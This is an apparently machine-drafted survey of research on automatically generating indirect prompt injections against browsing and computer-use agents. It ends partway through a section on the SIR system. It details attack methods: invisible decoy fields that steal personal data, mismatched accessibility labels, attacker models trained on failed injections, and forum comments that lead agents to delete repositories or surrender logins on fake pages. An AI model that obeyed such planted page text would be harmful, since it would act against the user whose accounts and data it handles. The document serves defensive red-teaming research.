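# Automated generation of adversarial web pages, pop-ups and other environmental content for AI agents

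## What a browsing agent sees, and who can write it

A browsing agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser, or a whole computer, on a user's behalf. To search for flights, fill in forms or answer messages, it reads pages that strangers have partly written. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone places in such content, rather than in the user's request, to redirect the agent. Researchers who test agents for this weakness have often written the hostile content by hand, but they increasingly use language and image models to generate it, including comments, hidden page elements, pop-ups, pictures and whole websites.

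The weakness arises because the model receives the user's request and the text of the page together. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, trace the problem to the fact that language models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. In their standard scenario, a user asks for help installing software, the agent opens a forum thread on the subject, and a comment there mixes genuine installation steps with a harmful command. If the agent runs the command, the attack succeeds without the attacker having to break into any system.

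### From page to click

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that agents share despite their different designs. The agent gathers the content of the current page and sends it to the model along with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent carries this out and repeats the cycle with the resulting page.

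An agent can receive the content of the current page in several forms, called observation channels. A screenshot shows the part of the page currently on the screen. The page code is the HTML, which the browser holds in memory as a tree of elements (the document object model, or DOM). The browser uses the DOM to build a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers. Each object in the accessibility tree has a role (such as button or menu item), states, properties and a short name, according to the relevant W3C standard, *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*.

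A page's raw HTML is complete but long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a report from the developer of a commercial agent, describes a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. However, many sites leave buttons unlabelled in the tree, and when a dialog covers part of a page, the tree may not show which element is on top, so an agent can click on something behind the dialog. Screenshots show what is on top, but models often miss small targets in them, such as the cells of a calendar. Vardanyan combines the tree with occasional screenshots. Other developers draw a numbered box around each clickable element in the screenshot, and the model answers with a number.

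The software then turns the model's answer into a click. If the model picks an element by number, the software looks up that number. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes a system in which a table built from the page links each number to the element's location in the code. That system tries an ordinary click there and, if that fails, triggers the click event by script. If the model works from pixels alone, it gives coordinates, and the software moves the mouse to that point and clicks whatever is there.

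Browsing agents fall into two broad types. A computer-use agent works mainly from screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard. A browser-use agent also receives a list of page elements and selects among them. The distinction has become less clear, because some agents now combine the two approaches. The version of the popular browser-use framework used in *Back to Basics* (2026) supplies both a screenshot and a numbered element list, and accepts either an element number or coordinates in reply. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also accepts either kind of reply. Papers also use the names differently. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reserves "computer-use" for agents that can reach the user's files and command line, so it counts OpenAI's Operator, which acts only on the web, as a browser-use agent. Liao and colleagues test the same product as a computer-use agent.

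The choice of channel affects how well agents do ordinary tasks a good deal. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,910 small interface tasks, changing only what the model received and how it indicated where to act. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot and coordinates alone. The larger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone (83.8% against 81.5%). Developers who build agents on smaller models therefore have a strong reason to supply the tree. Liao and colleagues also found that supplying it can lower attack success.

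### One button in three channels

A shop's page might have a link that looks like a button and reads "Add to cart". Its code also contains the address a click leads to and an accessibility label, which is text meant for screen readers, that reads "Add Chamukos tequila to cart". The wording comes from *What is an accessible name?*, a guide by the accessibility consultancy TPGi.

| Channel | Visible label | Accessibility label | Link destination |
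|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Yes | No | No |
| Page code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accessibility tree | Sometimes, as a separate text entry | Yes, as the element's name | Only if the software that prints the tree includes addresses |

TPGi explains that the hidden label overrides the name the browser would otherwise take from the visible text and put in the accessibility tree. WebAIM, another accessibility organisation, warns that nobody can find out an element's accessible name just by looking at the page. On an honest site the two labels agree closely enough, but the browser doesn't force them to. The same control could read "Cancel" on the screen and "Continue" in the tree, and lead to an address that matches neither. An agent using screenshots would then read "Cancel" and an agent using the tree would read "Continue", while a person watching the screen would see only "Cancel".

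An attack therefore reaches some agents and misses others. Cao and colleagues point out that instructions present only in the page code have no effect on an agent that works from rendered screenshots, whereas displayed text is also in the code and so reaches both agents that read screenshots and agents that read code. Words inside an image reach an agent that looks at the screen, but an agent that reads only code gets the image's file address and any description the site attached. Agents that combine channels work more flexibly, but Shapira and colleagues note that each added channel also widens the attack surface.

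### Who can write to a page

The insertion region is the part of a page or screen that the attacker is allowed to write. Its size depends on who the attacker is.

- The site owner controls everything the server sends, including visible text, accessibility labels, link destinations and scripts, and can change any of it between visits. An attacker obtains this position by setting up a site and getting the agent to visit it.
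- A compromised library comes close to that. Many sites load scripts from outside suppliers, for analytics or chat windows, and such a script ordinarily runs with the page's own permissions. Whoever takes over the script can add invisible elements or relabel buttons on every site that loads it, though without direct control of the site's server.
- An advertiser controls a slot, usually a frame that the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Within it the advertiser chooses the picture, the words and the destination. The advertising network's targeting also gives some choice of audience: Shapira and colleagues mention advertisements aimed at customers of a particular bank.
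- A commenter, reviewer, seller or sender of a message controls some text, and perhaps an image, in a field that the platform provides. Platforms normally strip out code, so this writer cannot set an accessibility label or hide an element. The text itself appears in all three channels.

Studies differ widely in which parts of a page they let an attacker write. Liao and colleagues allow text only where a site's users can normally type it, and criticise earlier work, including the attack system EIA and the test framework DoomArena, for assuming that the attacker controls the whole page. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, giving the attacker an ordinary user's privileges on other people's sites but also allowing it to run a site of its own. A result obtained with control of the whole page is evidence about malicious sites and hijacked scripts, but only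 weak evidence about a malicious comment on an honest site.

### How a model generates an injection

Most systems that generate injections automatically use a similar loop. The attacker model, usually a large language model, receives a page or a description of one, a goal (such as making the agent delete a code repository) and the region where the injection will go. It writes an injection, and a check discards any that break the rules. The target agent (the agent under test) then performs its normal task with the injection in place, and the attacker model uses the outcome as feedback for its next attempt.

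OpenAI's version, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also lets the attacker model test drafts before submitting an attack. The model can save a draft to a file and call a tool that places it in the insertion point, runs the target and returns a record of what the target did. It can then revise the draft and try again, and only the final submission counts. For attacks on screenshot-driven agents, the experimenters fix the region beforehand, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. Invalid attacks earn a reward of zero. This check matters because a model rewarded for successful attacks will look for shortcuts, such as editing parts of the environment that no outsider could touch. If the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must still contain the facts the agent needs for its real task.

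*ANGLER*, the system in Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), checks plans before any agent runs. Its compiler rejects a plan that names a surface the website does not have, or whose message does not match its goal. Once runs begin, the system prioritizes reworking attempts that nearly succeeded over starting again.

MUZZLE, the system of Syros and colleagues, also chooses its own insertion region. It first observes the target agent performing the task undisturbed, then ranks the page elements the agent encountered by their visibility, the privileges an attacker would need to write there and how much text would fit. It puts a placeholder in the best candidate and runs the agent again to see where the text appears in the model's input. It then writes the injection. If the attack fails, a separate judge model diagnoses the cause. MUZZLE rewrites the instructions if they reached the target's model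 but it did not follow them, and moves to the next element if they were missing or truncated.

These are all black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target model's weights or gradients. A white-box attacker has both, and can calculate which small change to a text or an image makes a desired action more likely. Wallace and colleagues note that such optimisation often requires white-box access, takes many queries and transfers poorly to other models. Black-box attacks still vary in how much access or knowledge the attacker has. GPT-Red often receives the probabilities that the target assigned to its words. MUZZLE intercepts the traffic between a locally installed agent and its model while it searches for attacks, but needs only a normal account to plant them afterwards. The attacker in Cao and colleagues' study knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design.

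### Why not a fixed list

A list of handwritten injections is easy to reuse and gives every agent the same test, but its main defect is that developers train against it. Wallace and colleagues argue that because such collections are small, models overfit to their attack patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Their own figures partly support this. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that human testers had written for a 2025 competition, apart from one grading error, but GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts when it wrote new attacks for the same scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's summary of the work, describes commonly used robustness evaluations as saturated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also gives a practical motive, which is to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent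 before outsiders exploit them.

The other reason is that an injection can succeed more often when it fits the situation. Cao and colleagues placed malicious emails in an inbox and gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro a harmless task, either replying to emails or summarising them. The agent attempted the malicious instruction in 96.67% of cases when replying and 16.67% when summarising. The instruction involved the kind of action that replying already requires. It takes little effort to have a model write a new injection for each page and task, whereas a fixed list cannot cover them all.

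It is less clear how much adaptation helps attackers. Huang and colleagues compared adaptive and non-adaptive attackers across eight agents, using the same tasks and number of runs, and found that adaptation raised the success rate from 15.24% to 20.36%. This is a modest gain, and most of the successes did not depend on feedback. Adaptation also makes agents harder to compare, since two agents may face different attacks.

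### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack meets its study's definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from such rates rest on comparing unlike things. Their main example is jailbreaking, which means getting chatbots to give forbidden answers, but the warning applies at least as much to web agents. An attack on an agent passes through several stages, and a study can start counting at any of them.

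An attack can be measured by whether the agent clicks the planted button or link, whether it then attempts the attacker's goal, and whether it causes the harm. Huang and colleagues record clicks separately and count a success only if the harmful change is still in place when the agent stops. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 92% of cases and achieved it in 66%. Syros and colleagues ran five trials in which the goal was to delete a user's forum account; the agent attempted this in all five and succeeded in one. An abandoned or failed attempt is poor evidence of resistance, since a more capable agent with the same susceptibility would have finished.

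The number of tries changes the figure as well. Liao and colleagues run each case three times and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, at least one of $k$ runs succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If runs were independent, an attack that works one time in five would score 49% under the three-run rule and 89% with ten runs. The inflation is smaller in practice because some cases succeed every time, but a three-run figure is still not comparable with a single-run one.

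Where a trial begins also affects the results. Liao and colleagues usually place the agent directly on the page that contains the injection, so that an agent that fails to find the page isn't counted as having resisted the attack. When they ran 50 of their most dangerous cases from the beginning of the task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 46% to 10% against Operator. In 15 of the 50 full-length trials, Claude never reached the injection.

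The last step is to decide whether the attack worked. Cao and colleagues have three language models vote on each record of the agent's actions, and report that the vote matched human labels on completed attacks 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues instead use scripts that inspect the computer's final state, arguing that a language model judge can itself be manipulated by the injection it reads.

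## Instructions hidden in a page's code

A page's code contains text that never appears on the screen, such as accessibility labels, developers' comments, metadata, and elements that a style rule has made transparent. Anyone who can edit the code can put an instruction in one of these places, where an agent may read it but a person looking at the page won't see it.

### EIA

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) described an early attack of this kind in *EIA*, short for environmental injection attack. The attack adds a decoy field to a web page and gets the agent to type the user's personal data there.

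The target was SeeAct, an agent framework that chooses each action in two steps. In the planning step, the model receives only the screenshot and describes what to do next, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the selection step, it receives the screenshot, that description and the page's elements as code, and picks the element to act on. Text hidden in the code can therefore influence only the selection step.

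EIA builds the decoy in one of two ways. Form injection adds a new form, with a sentence in its text or accessibility label telling the agent that this is the right place for, say, the recipient's name. Mirror injection copies the real field, including its styling and naming, and adds the sentence to the copy's accessibility label. In both cases the decoy has an opacity of zero, so the browser leaves room for it but draws nothing. Once the agent stops typing, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the decoy. The agent then nearly always continued the user's task as normal. The sentence comes from a template, not a language model, while the element around it varies from page to page.

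Liao and colleagues tested 177 single steps that involved personal data, using saved copies of real websites from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the decoy and typed the correct data into it. With GPT-4V, mirror injection succeeded in 70% of steps when the decoy came just above the real field in the code, 25% when it came just below, and 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. One likely reason is that the agent tends to take the first suitable field it meets. Form injection depended less on position. With the sentence in the form's text, it averaged 45% across the eight positions, against 38% for mirror injection. LLaVA, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, leaked far less, but it got only 10% of the steps right without an attack, against 78% for GPT-4V.

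The researchers also had a more ambitious goal, which was to make the agent type out the user's whole request. This failed every time while the decoy was invisible. The agent sometimes picked the decoy, but it had already decided what to type during the planning step, based on a screenshot that looked normal. When the researchers raised the opacity to 0.2, which made the text faintly visible in the screenshot, GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps.

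Even a fully transparent decoy element takes up room on the page. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, a strip of white space appeared above the box for the recipient's name. An attacker can avoid this by carefully choosing the decoy's position and size. The researchers made the change almost unnoticeable on five pages, and SeeAct still leaked data on four of them.

### AdvAgent

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) replaced the template with a trained attacker model. It also had a different goal. An action in SeeAct has three parts: an operation such as typing, the element it applies to, and a value such as the words to type. AdvAgent aims to change only the value. If the user asks for Microsoft shares, the attack aims to make the agent type NVIDIA into the investment box instead.

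The attack has to leave the screenshot identical. If $h$ is the original page code, $h_{adv}$ the altered code and $I$ the process that turns code into a picture, the condition is

$$I(h) = I(h_{adv}).$$

AdvAgent puts the injection in an attribute that the browser doesn't display, normally an accessibility label, next to the element the agent is about to use. Because this location is fixed in advance, the attacker searches only for the wording. However, the attacker has to predict which element the agent will use for the user's task.

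The injection contains a placeholder for the attacker's chosen target, so an attacker with a working injection can change the target from NVIDIA to Apple without querying the agent again. When Xu and colleagues swapped the targets of successful injections this way, 98.5% still worked against the GPT-4V agent.

To collect training data, GPT-4 writes ten injections for each training task. The system places each one in the page, lets the agent act, and records whether the action exactly matched the attacker's goal. The procedure is black-box because it needs only the agent's response. It produces sets of successful injections, $q^{(p)}$, and failed ones, $q^{(n)}$.

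The attacker model starts as Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its first round of training is supervised fine-tuning on the successes alone, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \log \pi_\theta\left(q_i^{(p)} \mid h\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(q \mid h)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, generates the injection $q$ given the page $h$, and $n_1$ is the number of successes. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce injections that worked. However, this round of training includes no failed injections, so the model can't learn what separates them from successful ones. In one of the paper's examples, changing a single pronoun was enough to turn a failed injection into a successful one.

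Training then continues with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse examples. Each pair here consists of one success and one of the $n_2$ failures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q_i^{(p)} \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_i^{(p)} \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q_j^{(n)} \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_j^{(n)} \mid h)}\right).$$

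The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Each fraction compares how likely the current model is to write an injection with how likely the frozen copy is. The loss falls when the current model raises the probability of the successful injection by a larger factor than that of the failed one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss.

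Xu and colleagues used 440 Mind2Web tasks from four domains (finance, medicine, housing and cooking), with 240 for training and 200 for testing. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of the test tasks against SeeAct running on GPT-4V, compared with 69.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 64.3% for injections that GPT-4 wrote without any training on feedback. Imitating successful injections therefore added little to prompting a strong model, and most of the improvement came from also training on failed injections with DPO. The gain from DPO was largest in cooking, where success rose from 49.2% to 98.0%.

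The injections were sensitive to their position in the code. Xu and colleagues took successful ones, which came after the element the agent was meant to use, and moved them in front of it. On average 71.0% still worked, but in finance only 26.0% did. When they moved the text from the accessibility label to the element's identifier, another attribute that the browser doesn't display, 97.0% still worked. Only 18.0% of the injections that worked on GPT-4V also worked on Gemini 1.5, but when the researchers trained the attacker on Gemini's own responses, its success rate reached 99.8%.

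These figures are hard to reconcile with EIA's failure to steal the full request. SeeAct's planning step receives only the screenshot, and in EIA's tests that step fixed the value the agent would type. AdvAgent changes that value without altering the screenshot. Perhaps its trained wording was forceful enough to override the plan during the selection step. Swapping one company for another is also a smaller departure from the plan than typing the user's entire request. AdvAgent's success rate covers one step on a saved page, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would complete a wrong purchase on a live site.

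### Genesis

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Genesis* that AdvAgent's attacker stops learning when its training ends. Genesis keeps a library of attack strategies and has a language model revise them as it goes, without training any model. Each strategy is either a prose description or a short program.

For each new task, Genesis retrieves the ten strategies whose original tasks were most similar, each with a score out of ten from its earlier use. The model randomly changes strategies that scored below five (mutation) and combines the strengths of those that scored above five into new strategies (crossover). It then writes an injection using these strategies as examples. If the agent's response exactly matches the attacker's goal, the attempt scores ten. Otherwise, a language model gives it a score from one to nine for partial progress. Another model call extracts a new strategy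 from the attempt and adds it to the library.

The finished text goes into a reserved slot in the page's HTML, either in an attribute that the browser doesn't display or in an element with zero opacity. As in AdvAgent, the search changes the text but not its location.

Zhang and colleagues also reran the older attacks on newer models, using 600 test tasks from the same four domains. The table gives their average attack success rates against SeeAct.

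| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 34.8% | 27.9% | 14.9% |
| AdvAgent | 43.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Genesis | 53.0% | 44.9% | 24.0% |

An attack counts as successful here if any of ten attempts works. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, Genesis's 24.0% against GPT-5 would correspond to under 3% per attempt. AdvAgent's rates are far below the 97.5% in its own paper, despite the extra attempts. Possible causes are that the target models are newer and that the people rerunning the attack had a competing system. Rates in different columns are also hard to compare, because the attacks used the same model as the target, so the attacker changes along with the agent.

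The evolutionary steps in Genesis (scoring, mutation and crossover) seem to add little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with full records of the agent's earlier responses for the attacker model to read, success against GPT-4o fell only from 53.0% to 50.8%. Without the strategy library, it fell to 29.9%, so remembering past attempts clearly helps. Most of the benefit apparently comes from letting a capable model read what happened in those attempts.

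Genesis's strategy library transferred between models. Strategies learned on GPT-4o had a 21.5% success rate against GPT-5, close to the 24.0% for strategies learned on GPT-5 itself. AdvAgent's finished injections transferred much less well, but Genesis's transfer test is easier to pass because Genesis writes a new injection for each task and has ten attempts at it.

### IPI-proxy

EIA, AdvAgent and Genesis all use saved pages. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) instead alters live pages on their way to the agent. Companies often restrict the agents they deploy to a list of approved sites, so a tester can't send the agent directly to a malicious test page. With IPI-proxy, the agent requests a page from an approved site, and a program on the network path forwards the request and inserts an injection into the HTML that comes back, without changing the site itself.

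A tester sets three things independently:

- The text comes from a library of 820 attack strings, which Chen and colleagues collected from six published benchmarks.
- The wrapping is an HTML comment, a block that style rules keep off the screen, or an ordinary paragraph of prose. The paragraph is visible, and a language model can write it to suit the instruction.
- The location is one of six places in the document: the head, the top of the body, after the first paragraph, the sidebar, the footer, or a comment inside a script.

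Together these allow 14,760 combinations for each page. A tester can hold the text constant and find out whether an agent is exposed to, for example, comments but not invisible blocks. Earlier systems mostly mixed these factors. Many of the attack strings are instructions to contact an outside address, and a separate server logs each contact as a success. That server would not record an agent being misled into buying the wrong item.

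The paper describes the tool but gives no attack success rates. It justifies the design by noting that outsiders can write to trusted sites through comments, wiki edits and third-party widgets. That supports only some of the settings, since a commenter normally can't add text to the page's head or a script.

### Where hidden text fails to reach the agent

Agents that work only from screenshots never receive this text, and others may miss it too, depending on how their software processes the page. Reducing the HTML to the accessibility tree removes comments and most attributes but, as Vardanyan explains, keeps labels and descriptions, so an instruction in an accessibility label gets through. *Not an A11y* (2026) uses the same gap on Android, with an app that displays harmless content and puts the instruction only in the accessibility tree. The hidden injections in *Frontier AI Risk Management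 Framework in Practice* (2026) instead carry an attribute that tells the browser to leave them out of the accessibility tree, so they would reach only agents that read the underlying code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with these losses in *BrowseSafe++* when they built a set of test pages from injections found on live websites. They converted every page into HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They checked that the injection appeared in all four versions and that a clean copy of the page looked harmless in each. If a page failed, they moved the injection and tried again, up to three times. About 30% of the pages from live sites never passed.

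Developers can also remove unrendered text on purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) shows how to find it. The researchers loaded each page in a real browser, waited 30 seconds, located the suspicious text and checked whether a person could have seen it. They counted 851 cases in elements no more than a pixel wide or high, and 281 in elements that the page's style rules set not to display. Such a check would catch many decoys, but Liao and colleagues warn that legitimate sites also use transparent elements, such as menus that fade in. Accessibility labels are a harder case because an agent may need them to tell what an icon with no visible text does.

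Another option is a detector that reads the page's text. VirusTotal, a conventional malware scanner, flagged none of EIA's altered pages, presumably because the instruction is ordinary language rather than malicious code. Language models do much better. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 recognised 97.39% of a set of EIA pages, but the set contained only attacks, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. However, the BrowseSafe++ study found that some models could identify injections when asked to look for them, yet followed the same injections while carrying out a task.

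The attacker also needs control of the page's code, which *MIRAGE* (2026) calls a largely impractical assumption. But some attackers own their pages, and the hidden injections that researchers have found on the live web show that they use this method.

### Results on 2026 models

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) is the closest retest. Saban wrote attacks by hand, based on published descriptions, and tried them on agents that received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. The attacks included text in invisible elements and accessibility labels, as well as pop-ups, visible notices and altered form labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of them in 140 trials of multi-step tasks, giving a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate. In a smaller test, Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions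 it saw on the page.

This is good evidence that simple hidden instructions no longer work on those two models, though only part of the 140 trials used hidden text. It is much weaker evidence about AdvAgent, because Saban didn't rerun its trained injections. An inexpensive automated attacker, which added random strings to the handwritten text and had five tries at each case, failed in all 100 trials. Saban regards these results as a lower bound on what attackers can achieve and expects those trained by reinforcement learning to do far better. The same two models were vulnerable in a coding test, where the strongest handwritten attack, hidden in a file of instructions for the agent, succeeded in all 40 trials against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

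Results on hidden text in code repositories are more mixed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested 43 real attacks from GitHub once on each of five recent models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna followed eight of them, and the other four models, including three from the Claude 5.5 family, followed none. In 22 of the 43 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the attack by returning no answer, so the user's task failed too. Removing HTML comments from the text before the models read it stopped every attack, but also removed every legitimate hidden instruction that projects had left for agents.

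Small models remain easy to attack this way. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent running on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which fetched pages containing instructions to send data to an attacker's address. The instructions worked in every trial when they were in the page's title or body, and in 96.7% of trials when they were in the metadata, so hiding the text barely reduced the attack's success rate against this agent.

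None of these tests uses a trained attacker that hides its text against a leading 2026 model. The BrowseSafe++ study comes closest on adaptation. Chen and colleagues found that injections from live websites succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but on 78.79% on average after an attacker model revised them using the agent's responses. The original injections appeared in both the screenshots and the code, so the increase shows the effect of rewriting the text, not of hiding it.

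## Comments, posts and other visible page text

Most people who write on a website can't edit its code, but they can reply to a forum post, ask about an item for sale or comment on a bug report. The site shows their words as ordinary text, which reaches agents through all three observation channels. But other users can read an injection of this kind, moderators can delete it, and the text field may limit its length. The attacker must also guess which of the site's many posts the agent will open.

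### How MUZZLE fits text to an agent's task

MUZZLE, a system built by Syros and colleagues, chooses where to place an injection by watching the agent perform its normal task and ranking the page elements where an outsider could write, rather than guessing. It runs in The Zoo, a group of web applications on a closed network that the researchers can reset to the same state after every run. One model condenses the intercepted traffic between the agent and its model into a list of actions, page elements and addresses, and another uses the list to score possible injection points.

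MUZZLE also gives the same agent the attacker's goal, such as deleting a code repository, as if it were an ordinary request. The record of that run shows which pages and buttons the goal requires. MUZZLE condenses the record into a short set of instructions, which it uses to build the injection.

The target agent repeats its task with a placeholder in the best-ranked place, and MUZZLE saves the request in which the placeholder first reaches the agent's model. It can then insert candidate texts into that request and send it to the model without running a browser. An attacker model keeps rewriting the text until the agent's model gives a reply that departs from the user's task. This step adapts PAIR, a jailbreaking method in which one model revises its prompts based on another model's answers.

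MUZZLE puts the text on the page and runs the whole agent only at this point. If the attack fails, it revises the text or its placement. Syros and colleagues timed only one search in detail. It took about 15 minutes, mostly to run the agent and reset the websites.

### What MUZZLE found

Syros and colleagues used four applications: Gitea (code hosting), Postmill (a forum), Classifieds (a marketplace) and Northwind (an interface to a company database). The user's tasks were ordinary, such as replying to open issues or asking a seller about an item. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent in the browser-use framework, with five runs for each goal.

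| Where the agent starts | Attacker's goal | Runs in which the agent pursued it | Runs in which it completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | Delete the repository | 3 | 1 |
| Gitea | Add an unauthorised collaborator | 4 | 2 |
| Gitea | Add a webhook to eavesdrop on the repository | 4 | 0 |
| Postmill | Delete the user's account | 5 | 1 |
| Postmill | Post a scam link | 3 | 2 |
| Postmill | Obtain the user's login details | 4 | 4 |
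| Classifieds | Delete the user's account | 3 | 1 |
| Classifieds | Remove a competing listing | 4 | 3 |
| Classifieds | Change the account's email address | 4 | 1 |
| Classifieds | Delete a table in Northwind | 5 | 2 |
| Gitea | Delete the user's Postmill account | 4 | 1 |

There are ten different goals because deleting the Postmill account appears twice. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. Some runs failed for practical reasons, such as the long form required to add a webhook. In others, GPT-4o returned to the user's task partway through, most often when the next step was clearly destructive.

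The researchers also tested other models and another agent framework. On Postmill, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 10 of 15 runs with GPT-4.1 and in 9 of 15 with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. On Gitea, the Agent-E framework, running GPT-4o, completed it in 7 of 15. Including the earlier runs, MUZZLE succeeded in 44 of 100. Syros and colleagues describe these as 44 distinct attacks, but many pursue the same goal on the same site, so the total is a better measure of how often MUZZLE succeeded than of how many separate weaknesses it found.

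GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B finished every attacker goal they began to pursue. GPT-4o finished 7 of 12 on the same forum tasks, so its advantage came mostly from abandoning attacks it had started to follow. The framework also mattered, with Agent-E finishing 7 of the 9 goals it pursued on Gitea, against 3 of 11 for browser-use. Agent-E uses one component to plan and another to operate the browser, and the planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded. If a comment misleads the browser component, the planner has no information about what that component is doing.

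Replies and comments worked best on all three sites where the agent started. On the forum, new posts quickly sank below newer ones, so the agent never saw them.

In the last two rows of the table, text on one site makes the agent do damage on another. A reply to a marketplace listing led the agent to delete the orders table in Northwind, which had nothing to do with the user's request. These attacks succeeded in three of ten runs. Each site kept its own login session, so the agent had to sign in to the other site with credentials it already held. The damage a comment can do therefore depends on which sites the agent can log in to. An agent with access only to the marketplace could not have changed the database.

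Attacks succeeded most often when the goal was to steal login details. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended not to hand these over when a comment contained a direct request for them. MUZZLE instead sent the agent to the attacker's site, where a fake login page collected them. This attack requires a website as well as a comment, but an attacker can easily set one up.

Half of the 18 successes with GPT-4o and browser-use came on the first attempt and half after revision. Revision mattered most for the attack on Northwind, which first succeeded in the third round and succeeded again in the sixth. Syros and colleagues did not test an attacker with the same number of attempts but no feedback, so some of this gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

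They also tested MUZZLE's parts separately on the goal of adding a collaborator, with revision switched off. Placing the text in an issue's title failed because it was too long for the field. Only the combination of a well-chosen place and rewritten text worked, in two of five runs. The same combination had no first-round successes in the main experiment, so this difference could easily be chance.

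In another comparison, MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 86.7% of runs, and a fixed template from WASP, an earlier test set, succeeded in 20%. The researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, which favours MUZZLE. None of the agents had a dedicated defence. The researchers later ran nine detectors over the recorded pages. Of those with a low false alarm rate, the best caught 32% of injections and flagged 5.5% of clean pages. Another detector caught about 90% of injections but flagged 98% of clean pages.

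### SIR

MUZZLE starts from scratch with each new goal. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps what the attacker learns in a library that it can use on later cases, and tests newer models. The 50 cases come from RedTeamCUA, in which a computer-use agent reads a forum thread and then works on the computer's files and command line. The attacker can write only one comment, and only in that thread.

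The library starts with 11 principles, each briefly describing a way to present a harmful step. Seven concern the comment's content, and four its style and placement. The attacker model, Grok 4.3, first drafts a comment from the user's request and the attacker's goal. It then selects a few principles and rewrites the draft to follow them. Finally, it removes openly hostile wording and takes into account any principles learned from earlier failures. The researchers put the comment in the forum, run the agent for up to 50 steps and then inspect the computer with scripts.

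After a failure, the same model acts as an analyser, with different instructions. It reads a summary of the run containing the comment, the agent's first stated reaction to it, any errors and the agent's final action. It then identifies what stopped the attack and proposes a new principle for getting past it. SIR adds the principle to the library, removes near-duplicates and keeps the five most promising principles. All cases share the library, so a failure on one can change the first attempt on the next without any model training.

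The attacker knows the user's request and sees the agent's screen, its actions, the outcome and any explanation of its reasoning that the software returns, but not the model's weights, word probabilities or hidden reasoning. Someone who posts a comment on a real forum for strangers' agents to find would have none of this information, and could only guess the user's request from the topic of the thread. That person could still practise on their own copy of a commercial agent and apply what they learned to other people's agents.

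### The joint success criterion

Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run. Formally, the attacker looks for the comment

$$z^* \in \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \Pr_{s \sim P_V(\cdot \mid b,\, \mathcal{E}[z])}\left[\mathcal{O}^{\text{adv}}(s)=1 \,\wedge\, \mathcal{O}^{\text{ben}}(s)=1\right].$$

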